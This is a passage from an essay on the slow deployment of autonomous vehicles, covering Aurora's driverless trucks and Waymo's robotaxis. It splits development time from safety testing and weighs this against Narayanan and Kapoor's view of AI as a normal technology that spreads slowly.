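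For much of that time, Aurora's trucks ran with an observer in the driver's seat, which the trucks' manufacturer had requested within weeks of the launch. Aurora kept calling the trips driverless because the observers did not drive. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) promised a new fleet without this "partner-requested observer" in the second quarter of 2026, and the new trucks arrived late in the summer. No regulator had asked for the observers. The manufacturer was not yet satisfied with its own vehicle, so this delay belongs under development or validation. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that late hardware deliveries and quality checks at its partners' factories also slowed the assembly of trucks.

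Like Waymo, Aurora launched long before it had statistical proof of safety. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's autonomous vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. Even with no crashes, that distance would show only that the trucks crash less than once every 147,000 miles or so. The lack of proof is more worrying for a truck that can weigh 80,000 pounds than for a taxi. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, told FMCSA that granting the exemption would be "regulatory malpractice".

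Money may matter more for trucks than it did for Waymo, which has Alphabet's backing. Aurora lost $234 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $3 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). It needs a large fleet soon, and it aims to have 200 trucks in operation by the end of December. It expected to build 20 a week from early December, which would add about 80 by the end of the year, so it would need about 120 at the start of the month. In late October it had about 20 on the road and another 20 ready. The target looks out of reach, or at best very tight.

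The truck case only weakly supports the division of the lag, because Urmson led both Google's project and Aurora, the two technologies overlap heavily, and both companies launched in states with very few requirements. A better test would be a machine from a different field in a country with strict rules. Trucks in California come a little closer, because the state did not allow heavy driverless trucks on its roads until April 2026. A company that was ready to drive from Phoenix to Los Angeles in 2025 would have had to wait for the law to change.

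### Slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. New methods may appear every few months, but organisations change much more slowly. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings around them.

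Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to foresee every situation it will face in use. Their example is a tool from the medical software company Epic meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that the doctor had noticed the infection.

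Robotaxis fit this argument in some ways. Waymo's cars had an excellent record on city streets, but that record didn't show how they would behave in a closed freeway lane. However, if the division of the fifteen years is roughly right, most of that time went into making a car that could drive, and only about a fifth into showing that it was safe. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that products take a long time both to become reliable and to spread. The division still matters for forecasts, because better AI could shorten development a great deal, as deep learning did for cars. It can't do as much to shorten a test that consists of waiting for rare events.

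Most AI work isn't physical, and Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that robotaxis are a poor guide to much of it, because their strongest claims are about dangerous tasks. But whether a person can catch a mistake before it does harm seems to matter more than whether the work is physical. A lawyer can read a draft contract before she signs it, while nobody can check a car's decision to brake before the car acts on it. A robot that moves boxes inside a fence should therefore have a short wait before use, and some software should have a long one. Karpathy makes this point about programming, where a single security flaw can expose the records of millions of people.

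Another reply is that future AI will be more general than a robotaxi and will need less testing for each new task. Aurora makes a modest version of this claim when it says its software is now "sufficiently generalized" to expand across the southern United States. The best argument for the claim is that human drivers take a test lasting well under an hour, because examiners have seen millions of people pass it and know roughly how they drive afterwards. Similarly, once a model has done many jobs safely, a regulator might reasonably ask for less evidence about the next one.

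However, a machine first has to gain the experience, and the experience has to be relevant. People who drive well in town usually manage on a freeway, but Waymo's cars drove into freeway roadworks after more than a hundred million miles on city streets. Skill at one task may not predict skill at another in a machine as it does in a person, so a regulator can't yet assume that it carries over. General software has so far reduced development more than testing. Testing in Denver still took a year, although most of the software was ready before the first car arrived.

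The third reply is that the slow part ends. Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, or by a factor of about three and a half each year. Its cars now drive 4 million miles a week, about one in every 16,000 miles driven in the United States. If their mileage grew as fast as paid rides have, they would account for a tenth of all American driving in about six years.

This is good reason to think that a fifteen-year wait need not lead to an equally slow expansion, but rapid growth did not begin at launch. Waymo drove hardly any driverless miles for about two years after its Phoenix launch, and Aurora had about 20 trucks after seventeen months. Aurora expects to have 30,000 trucks by 2030. If it reaches 200 this December, it will need to multiply its fleet by three and a half each year for four years, matching Waymo's best pace for about twice as long as Waymo kept it up.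 Waymo's growth has already slowed in California.
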